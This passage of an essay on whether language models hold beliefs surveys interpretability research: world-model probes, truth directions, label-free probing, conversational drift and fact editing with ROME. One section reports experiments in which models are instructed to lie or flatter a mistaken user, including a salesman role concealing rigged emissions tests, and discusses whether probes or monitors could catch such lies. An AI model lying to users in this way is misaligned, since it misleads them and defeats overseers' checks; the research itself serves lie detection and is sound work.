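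The term "belief state" applies equally to numbers in a spreadsheet, so calling these probabilities a belief state doesn't make them credences. The network should also use them, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether it uses them to compute its updates. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) later found some evidence that it does. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, they report that attention heads in similar networks carry out a restricted form of the calculation, adapted to the way attention processes positions in parallel. A credence should also affect more than the prediction of symbols. If the network had anything to gain from the machine being in state A, a change in the probability of that state from 0.68 to 0.38 should change what the network does.

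It is also unclear which machine's hidden states the probabilities describe, because infinitely many machines with different hidden states can produce the same stream of symbols with the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the smallest of these machines, but a different one may have produced the stream, and nothing in the network's training distinguishes the two.

Researchers have since looked for belief states in more natural text. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and the active one changed from time to time to one of its two neighbours. A probe on a new model trained on these documents identified the active direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent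 for an ideal observer with full access to the process. But a model trained on documents where the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 52 percent on the same test. The probe's success therefore came mostly from the model recognising the signs of each direction, and only a little from its having learned which directions follow which.

Results from larger models are more tentative. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features that might encode belief states. In five of them, the combined coordinates predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also gave a positive result when Levinson steered the model with it. Its score was 0.42, not far above the best score of 0.36 for a group of randomly chosen features. The corners of the group that passed both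 tests seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. If so, the model was estimating what kind of text it was processing, which is very different from having a credence about the world outside the text.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Meta's Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers drawn from a distribution with a fixed average and spread. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions closely matched that distribution. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions quickly moved to the new average but became more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. This resembles how a sensible person becomes less certain after a surprise. The activations for different averages lay along a curve, so a single direction for the average described them poorly.

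### Maps of place, time and colour

Some language models arrange their vectors like maps. Levinson cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that found subspaces encoding physical distance and distance in time. Kenneth Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues linked activations in BERT, an earlier language model, to a standard three-dimensional colour space. These models were trained only on text, so the arrangements must reflect how people write about colours and places.

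According to structural theories, vectors represent colours or places largely because of such a match. The usual objection is that a structure fits too many things. Suppose the vectors for red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square, in that order. If every vector were reassigned to the next colour along, all the distances would still match. Eight assignments fit equally well, counting rotations and reflections. Real colour space is less symmetrical, which excludes some of these, but the same structure could still match something other than colour. A row of evenly spaced vectors could stand for years, house numbers or the floors of a building.

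Othello has the same problem. Rotating the board by half a turn, or reflecting it in either diagonal, preserves both the starting position and the rules. A probe could therefore label every square with its mirror image, and the relations between the squares would fit just as well. A vector is tied to C5 rather than its mirror image because the token "C5" produces the vector and the vector affects predictions about C5. Another version of the network was trained on championship games, where that token exists because a person put a disc on the square. A program generated the 20 million random games, so there were no discs for those vectors to represent, and they represent at most positions in an abstract game.

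The objection shows that structure alone is not enough, but structure still matters. Causal links and use can settle what each vector stands for, and the structure then determines whether the vectors correctly represent the relations between those things.

### Street maps and good directions

A model can predict very well without such a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the game and assigns each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. So a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board.

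They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow the continuations that distinguish those states. They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models nearly always chose legal turns and usually found the shortest route, but they did poorly on the new tests. The street map reconstructed from the models' routes included streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The models' navigation also broke down when they were forced to take detours.

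*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined models trained on three kinds of route: shortest paths, slightly varied shortest paths, and random walks. Examining the models' internals gives a different picture of one of them.

| Training routes | Intersections a probe could identify reliably | Streets a probe could recover | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
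| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Varied shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The model trained on random walks has an accurate map and uses it. In one test, the researchers chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. They let the taxi reach X, then subtracted the vector for X from the activations and added the vector for T. In 93 percent of cases, the model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8 percent of the time when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections.

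The model's mistakes come mainly from losing track of the taxi's location. The vectors for different intersections overlap, and late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true location weakens. Another intersection's vector may then become the strongest, and the model may produce a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi actually is. When the researchers reinforced the correct location throughout each ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. These errors are good examples of misrepresentation, which many theories of content require. The wrong vector helps explain the wrong turn, just as a driver's false belief about where she is explains hers.

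The same model also has a separate representation of the direction to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi headed that way. The two representations resemble a belief and a desire. Changing the represented location while keeping the destination fixed makes the model choose a move that leads there from the new location, as Chalmers's belief-desire-action principle would predict. However, the model has a desire only in a very limited sense, because the prompt sets the destination and the model follows wandering routes like those in its training data instead of taking the quickest way.

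An interpretationist like Davidson and a representationalist could disagree about this model, because under difficult conditions it behaves as one would expect of someone with a badly confused idea of Manhattan, while its activations contain a good map. For the two models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the models' maps are poor.

### Orbits without gravity

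A model may also track the state of a world without representing the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had not encountered. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law, which says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, should have needed few examples. But the transformer predicted the forces poorly, and its predictions implied a nonsensical law that changed with the set of solar systems the researchers used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which examines why this happens, notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

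In a similar test, models trained on Othello tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal moves, even when the discs were different. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned about legal moves instead of the board. But the taxi results suggest that a model can group states by the moves they allow and still tell them apart. The model with the accurate map also gives similar vectors to intersections that allow the same turns, and this makes it more reliable, since confusing two such intersections seldom leads to an illegal move.

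The orbit result is strong evidence against attributing beliefs about gravity to the model, but weaker evidence against attributing beliefs about planets. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular path that a model could continue without computing a force. Kepler had beliefs about where Mars would be, and predicted orbits very well, without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

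### From small models to large ones

Othello-GPT and the taxi model refute the general claim that a network trained only to predict tokens must lack an internal model of the world its tokens describe. The experiments don't show how often networks form such a model. Of three networks trained on different kinds of taxi route, one had a good map and two had bad ones. A smaller network trained on random walks also had a good map, so the difference seems to come mainly from the training data. Nobody can inspect the training text of a large language model closely enough to say which of these cases the model resembles on a given subject.

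The hidden processes that Shai and colleagues used were also small, with three to five states and two or three symbols. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and far more possible situations than its vectors have dimensions, so it would have to compress its belief states, and nobody knows what it would leave out. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has 25 million weights for one board game, so it has room for a separate rule for each part of the board.

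These training sets contain nothing false, which is their most important difference from ordinary text for attributing beliefs. Every list of Othello moves records a legal game, and every taxi ride follows real streets. A state that tracks what the tokens imply would therefore be identical to one that tracks what is true, and no probe or edit could distinguish them. Ordinary text contains lies, mistakes and fiction, so the two states can differ in a model trained on it.

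## Attempts to read what a model takes to be true

Researchers can compare an Othello model's vectors with a complete record of the game, but they have no complete record of the world to compare with the vectors of a model trained on ordinary text. Instead, they can collect sentences that are undisputedly true or false and look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two. Several groups have found such a pattern, but it has been difficult to show that it concerns truth and that it stays the same when the wording, subject or conversation changes.

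### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

For their 2023 probe, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, roughly half of them true. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the activation at the last token, the only position that has information from the whole sentence. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the rest of the procedure. The models were OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which have 32 layers each, and they trained a separate classifier on each of five layers, ranging from the sixteenth to the last. Each classifier was a small network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and an output between 0 and 1. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true sentences about a particular topic have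 in common.

This design tests transfer between topics, but hardly any of the sentences contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and added sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes trained on affirmative sentences did worse than chance on the negated ones. Adding 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data did little to improve performance on negated scientific facts.

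A probe that detected nothing relevant would be right about half the time. These probes scored worse than that, so they must have detected something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences and falsehood in negated ones. One possibility is word association, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same two associated words.

The method is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge from training data to output, uses it to score the four possible answers to a multiple-choice question and picks the one with the highest score. This is an easier task for the probe than sorting true from false, because the correct answer only has to score higher than the other three, and its score may still be low.

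### Searching without labels

A deeper problem than the shortage of negations is that labels record what the people who wrote them think is true, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect human opinion. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace labels with a logical constraint: the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no. They expected few features other than truth to satisfy this constraint.

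For each question qᵢ, they write one text that answers it "Yes" (xᵢ⁺) and another that answers it "No" (xᵢ⁻). They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts, to remove differences that come only from the last word. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

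L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min[p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)]² }

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one number is close to 0. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two readings of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Readings of 1 and 0 incur no loss, and neither do readings of 0 and 1, so the search separates the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 percent. The readings are also not credences, because the loss favors extreme values however unsure the model is. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 incur a loss of 0.0001.

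"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had been trained on nine of the ten datasets and was left out of the averages. Across the other five, the label-free probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. On GPT-J, the only one of the six that generates text in the way current chatbots do, the label-free probe was right 61.7 percent of the time.

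In another test, closer to the question of belief, they began the prompt with several questions and wrong answers to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This result is suggestive, though it comes from only one model. UnifiedQA's activations still distinguished right from wrong answers when its output did so less well, much as a person might know the answer but go along with the group.

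Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter z. Suppose it gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has a z, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof does not establish whether a linear probe could learn such a rule from real activations, but Herrmann and Levinstein's experiments suggest that something similar does happen. On pairs of simple sentences and their negations, their label-free probes for LLaMA 30b had a very low loss but an accuracy between 50 and 57 percent.

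Farquhar and colleagues then showed that the search can pick up an irrelevant feature of the prompt instead. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The search's accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell to 50 percent, and many runs perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

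In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion. The prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", and the researchers point out that the probes may have detected whether that last word matched the one in Alice's opinion. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes.

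Word matching cannot explain another of their results. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt described Alice, who always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism but had not yet given an opinion on the text. Nearly half the probes still predicted the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler search methods kept giving the right answer, so this effect was less general.

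One of those simpler methods, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which activations differ most and ignores logical consistency. It made much the same predictions as the method of Burns and colleagues. Both methods' predictions apparently come mostly from pairing the two answers and finding the largest remaining difference. When the prompt contains nothing distracting, that difference often corresponds to the right answer. This is a real finding about how these models organise their activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference will correspond to the right answer on another prompt.

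Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features are as consistent as truth. If there were only a few, as a defender could hope, researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. But representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of opinions may be consistent too.

### A direction that transfers

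Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to using labels but chose their sentences more carefully. Their datasets contain short, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They also included negated versions of some statements, as well as pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They studied three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model.

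They first looked for where the model might store a verdict on a sentence. They asked the 13-billion-weight model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then replaced activations one at a time with those from a run in which the sentence said "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the last word of the sentence and the full stop after it, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to output its verdict. They fitted their probes to the second group.

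In the 13-billion and 70-billion models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on Spanish vocabulary. The two kinds of sentence seem to have little in common apart from being true or false. The probability of the wording does not explain the result. False negated sentences tend to be more probable than true ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the country to which the 70-billion model gives the highest probability is France. Among negated sentences, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words, and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance.

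Negation still caused problems. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for sentences about cities was nearly opposite to the direction for their negations. The two were at right angles in middle layers and lined up only in later ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain such failures using two directions instead of one in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Along the first, true sentences lie on one side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the second, true and false sentences swap sides when the sentences are negated.

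A small example shows why this matters. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the relevant part of the activation is

h = τg + τns

where g = (1, 0) is the general direction and s = (0, 2) is the one that reverses. The four kinds of sentence then have these activations:

| Sentence | Activation | Reading along (1, 2) | Reading along (1, 0) |
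|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A researcher who trains only on affirmative sentences finds the direction (1, 2), which classifies all of them correctly but misclassifies every negation. If the training data also includes negations, the researcher can find (1, 0), which classifies every sentence correctly. The example also explains why the angle between the directions for affirmative and negated sentences changes from layer to layer. If s has length k, these directions are (1, k) and (1, −k), and their dot product is 1 − k². The directions are nearly opposite when k is large, at right angles when k is 1, and nearly parallel when k is small.

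The second direction may have nothing to do with truth. In the example, it has the same sign whenever the city and the country belong together, so it could represent association, which Marks and Tegmark suggest as an explanation for their own results. Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that it would be quite unlike human mental life to have a whole direction for truth that is idle or serves only a few cases. The association explanation would partly answer this objection, because a direction for association would be useful in all kinds of text.

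*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to compute the resulting probe. The method fits one direction to the truth labels and another to whether the statement is negated, projects each activation onto both, and combines the two numbers into a verdict. *Truth is Universal* reports that the same two-dimensional arrangement appears in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and that its classifier is 94 percent accurate on simple statements and 95 percent at detecting more complex lies.

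Researchers disagree about how far such results extend. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, report support for the hypothesis that a single flat boundary separates true from false across tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) is more pessimistic. It transforms statements on which probes do well and uses the probability the model assigns to the new versions to measure how unfamiliar they are. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that the representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

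### Does the model use the direction?

Marks and Tegmark also altered the activations. They gave the model two labelled examples and then a sentence about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". While the model processed a false sentence, they added the truth direction to the activations at its end. They measured the effect by comparing D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", in three situations:

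effect = (D for altered false sentences − D for false sentences) / (D for true sentences − D for false sentences)

If D is normally −0.6 for false sentences and 0.8 for true ones, and the alteration raises it from −0.6 to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means that, after the alteration, the model labels false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 at making false sentences pass as true and 0.97 at the reverse. This direction was a difference of averages. A direction from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, classified the Spanish sentences about as accurately but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. One would expect this gap if the vector that best recovers a feature differs from the vector that stores it.

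One of their comparisons makes the experiment less decisive. Directions that separate likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, although they are poor at telling true sentences from false ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish sentences they used for the test, but they list it as an unsolved question. So a direction can change which sentences a model labels true without reliably separating true sentences from false ones. The experiment also measures only these labels. If the altered model had a new belief about what a Spanish word means, it should also translate the word differently, and a label of "TRUE" doesn't show that it would.

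### Changes over a conversation

People keep most of their beliefs during a conversation and revise some in response to what they hear. The usual rule for updating credences is that someone who learns E should believe each claim as strongly as they previously believed it on the supposition that E is true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model has to meet any requirement like this, but they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation.

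Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", recorded the activation at each possible answer, and fitted a linear probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. When they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, this first probe rated wrong answers as more factual than right ones. It may have been detecting which answer was appropriate to give. They added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that the new probe had to rely on something that stayed the same whether or not the model was meant to reverse its answers.

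The researchers then replayed whole conversations, including one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation but processed the chatbot's words as if they were its own. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that it now rated the incorrect answers as factual. The researchers counted denials of consciousness as correct, which some people would dispute, but the chakra conversation had the same effect.

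Gemma's answers changed along with its activations. Its accuracy on general questions was 99 percent with no conversation and 95 percent after either conversation. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to zero. With UnifiedQA, by contrast, misleading prompts changed the output but not the reading. A monitor that looked for a gap between what Gemma represents as true and what it outputs would have found none.

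A further experiment makes it hard to accept that Gemma had changed its mind. Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument in which two copies of a language model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A person who changed their mind every time they switched sides in a debate would not have much of a belief either way. The researchers prefer to say that the model is playing a role.

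Stories had much less effect. The probe's readings for questions about the sun barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside it. But the user asked these questions after the story was over, when a sensible answer would be about the real sun. The experiment doesn't show what the probe's readings would have been halfway through the story.

Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions transferred better between subjects in larger models. But Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations also changed the readings more in larger models, with weaker shifts in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and little change in a 4-billion-parameter one. They also tested Burns and colleagues' label-free method, which usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation. Steering was also unreliable, because the same vector could push answers in opposite directions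 at different points in a conversation.

### Changes from layer to layer

Yang and colleagues found that the factuality directions for honest and lying runs begin nearly parallel and end nearly opposite. They think the model first represents whether the statement is true, in much the same way whatever the instructions, and then transforms this into the answer the instructions call for. The pattern also appeared when the model was not told to lie. In one prompt, the model played a Volkswagen salesman told to do whatever it could to make a sale, and a customer asked whether the rigged emissions test had been an accident.

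In another test, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to describe the plant's position from Bob's point of view. The direction for left and right rotated between early and late layers about as much as the factuality direction did. The rotation is therefore not specific to deceit. It may happen whenever a model works out one answer and has to give its opposite.

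They measured rotation as the largest drop in the cosine between the two directions from a layer in the first half of the model to one in the second half, so a complete reversal, from 1 to −1, scores 2. To test whether a score could be due to chance, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputed the score each time.

| Task | Average rotation | Probability of a score this high with shuffled labels |
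|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 1.45 | less than 0.0001 |
| Describing another person's view | 1.40 | less than 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Answering questions the model gets wrong | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The results for lying and for perspective are clear, but the rotation for flattery is no greater than shuffled labels produce. The last task was meant as a comparison in which no rotation should occur, yet its rotation was greater than shuffled labels produce. The researchers note that true and false were harder to separate in that task and did not lie along a straight line, so the cosine means less there. In their patching experiments, the attention heads that made the model lie also produced the rotation, but the researchers conclude only that the lying and the rotation have a common cause.

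When Yang and colleagues told a model to lie, its representations of true and false statements at some layers still looked the same as in an honest run, so a probe at those layers could in principle catch the lie. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the reversal was present about a third of the way through the model, as soon as any reliable reading was possible, and it persisted in later layers. Instructed lying may therefore leave the original representation of truth in place through some layers, while a long conversation could replace it from the first layer where it can be reliably read. This remains a conjecture until both are tested in a single model, because the two groups used different models and read them at different positions.

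### Truth, opinion, authorship and supposition

The probes could be detecting several things other than what the model takes to be true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial sentences they cannot distinguish being true from being commonly believed or easy to verify. Friedman and Duede add reasonableness and acceptance by experts. Researchers could test the probes on popular myths, but they would need myths that the model reliably rejects when accuracy matters, for instance when it has to make a prediction that depends on the facts. Otherwise, a probe that marks a myth as true could be tracking popular opinion, or it could be correctly detecting that the model believes the myth.

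Farquhar and colleagues ran label-free probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. A method that read off what the model takes to be true should not have needed these instructions, which change the kind of answer one would expect the text to contain.

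This suggests that the probes may track what the text's author would say. Lampinen and colleagues mention an argument by Shauli Ravfogel and others for how training could produce such a feature. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. If a text has already placed Paris in Japan, its next claim is more likely to be wrong, so it helps a model to represent whether the text so far has been accurate. The feature would concern the author's reliability, but to compute it the model would need some record of the facts, such as where Paris is.

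The lying experiments are evidence against the view that probes find only what the author would say. An author told to lie would say the false thing, but the early layers still separated true from false in the usual way. The replayed conversations support that view. Both results make sense if a model computes more than one property of this kind, and the layer, the prompt and the training examples determine which one a probe finds.

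Friedman and Duede are most concerned that the probes may be detecting acceptance instead of belief. An accepted claim would also influence the output, fit in with other claims and occur in many subject areas, so it could pass most tests for belief. But they say that beliefs respond to evidence, while what a person accepts varies with what is at stake. An experimenter could therefore hold the evidence fixed and vary the stakes, for example by describing a structural calculation first as a classroom exercise and then as the plan for a bridge. If the probe's reading for "the surface has no friction" changed, the probe would seem to be detecting acceptance. Standard probe datasets consist of isolated sentences with no stakes. This test would not convince some philosophers, who think that human beliefs are themselves fragmented and differ from one context to another.

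For short factual sentences on their own, the simplest explanation of the transfer between numbers, cities and Spanish words is that the larger models do represent something close to truth, as far as their training has revealed it. Within a conversation, the same direction seems to follow what the current speaker treats as true. Scored on accuracy, coherence and uniformity, the methods compare as follows:

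| Method | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Good on affirmative sentences | Poor, since negation defeats it | Good across topics, poor across sentence forms |
| Label-free search | Moderate, and near chance on simple sentences in LLaMA 30b | High by construction, which proves little | Poor, since it depends on the prompt |
| Difference of averages on simple facts | High in larger models | Good if the training data include negations | Good across topics, with different directions in some layers |
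| Two directions | High (94 percent on simple statements) | Good for negation | Similar in three models |
| Probe trained with opposite-day examples | High outside long conversations | Survives reversed instructions | Poor across conversations |

Uniformity might improve with a better rule for choosing which layer to probe. Herrmann and Levinstein note that probes for sentences joined by "and" or "or" work best at later layers than probes for simple sentences, perhaps because the model has to evaluate the parts first. A method that predicted the right layer for each kind of sentence would still be uniform in their sense. No comparable method is available yet for conversations, where probing the same layer on the same question can give opposite readings at different points.

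### Translating activations into sentences

Each of these probes tests only for something researchers chose in advance. An activation oracle, a newer tool, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder token and ask, for instance, what the other model is about to do or whether it takes a certain claim to be true. They train the oracle on activations for which they already know the right answers. A reliable oracle would be a major step toward building Chalmers's thought log.

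It is easy to trust the oracle's answers too much because they are fluent. Suppose the activation comes from the end of "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and the oracle answers that the model takes the sentence to be false. The oracle may have reconstructed the sentence from the activation and judged it false using its own stored information about Chicago.

To find out, researchers should use cases where the two models disagree. The model under study might have learned an invented fact in extra training, or be a weaker model that gets certain questions wrong. If the oracle reports those errors, they must come from the activation. Researchers should also give the oracle the sentence as plain text, without the activation, to see how much it can guess.

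Another check is to train a second network to reconstruct the activation from the oracle's description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description captures most of what was in the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the model believes. Suppose the activation is (10, 1), where the first number encodes the subject and the second encodes truth. A description that gets the subject right but attributes the opposite belief to the model might lead to (10, −1). The squared error is 4 and the squared length of the original is 101, so the reconstruction would still be 96 percent accurate by that measure.

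Researchers can test the oracle's verdict more directly by altering the activation. If they push the activation along a truth direction far enough to change the model's answer, the oracle's report should change too, but an equally large push in a random direction should not change it. They should also try the oracle on the tests that earlier probes failed: a negated version of each sentence, a prompt in which Alice has an opinion, and a long conversation about chakras.

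## Changing the vectors and watching what the model does

A belief explains an action only if the person would have acted differently without it. If a woman drives the long way home because she believes the bridge is closed, she would have crossed it had she believed it was open. Probes and activation oracles only read activations, so testing whether a belief explains a model's action requires changing the activations and checking whether the action changes.

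Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of a disc changed which moves the model predicted. A belief about the real world should have wider effects. A model that came to believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should tell tourists to visit Italy to see it, name a different nearby river, and stop listing the tower among the sights of Paris.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

If a model has lasting beliefs, they are in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the relevant weights with a method called causal tracing. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

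1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model lost much of its information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one position and layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of an activation is the difference between the last two runs:

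effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.401, that activation's effect would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 statements and averaged the effects. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward steps accounted for much more of the effect at that position than attention did. They concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those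 facts to the end of the prompt.

To test this, they changed the weights with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward step, W, as a store of facts. A vector k that identifies the subject goes in, and a vector Wk that encodes facts about the subject comes out. The researchers computed k\* for a subject by averaging over texts that end with its name. They then searched for an output v\* that would make the model predict the new answer, and changed the matrix to

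Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, helps limit the damage to other stored facts. The change that taught the earlier two-weight network "Fish have eggs" is a simple case of this formula. The network's weights W were (½, ½), the input k\* was (1, −1), the output Wk\* was 0, and the desired output v\* was 1. If C is the identity matrix, Λ is ½ and the change is (½, −½), as before.

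On 7,500 false statements, the edit made the new answer more probable than the true one nearly every time, and 96.4 percent of the time with reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose correct answer was the old one, the model gave that answer the higher probability 78.1 percent of the time before the edits and 75.4 percent afterwards. Training one layer on the new statement in the ordinary way reduced this to 40.4 percent. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. These results count against Ramsey and colleagues' claim that a network can't gain or lose one stored fact at a time.

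However, the edits don't change everything that a new belief would change. An online investigation, *But is it really in Rome*, describes an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, across from St Peter's Basilica, but only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". Given a prompt about Rome, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and it still produced the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt about Paris. Another edit made the model give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, but the model went back to French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

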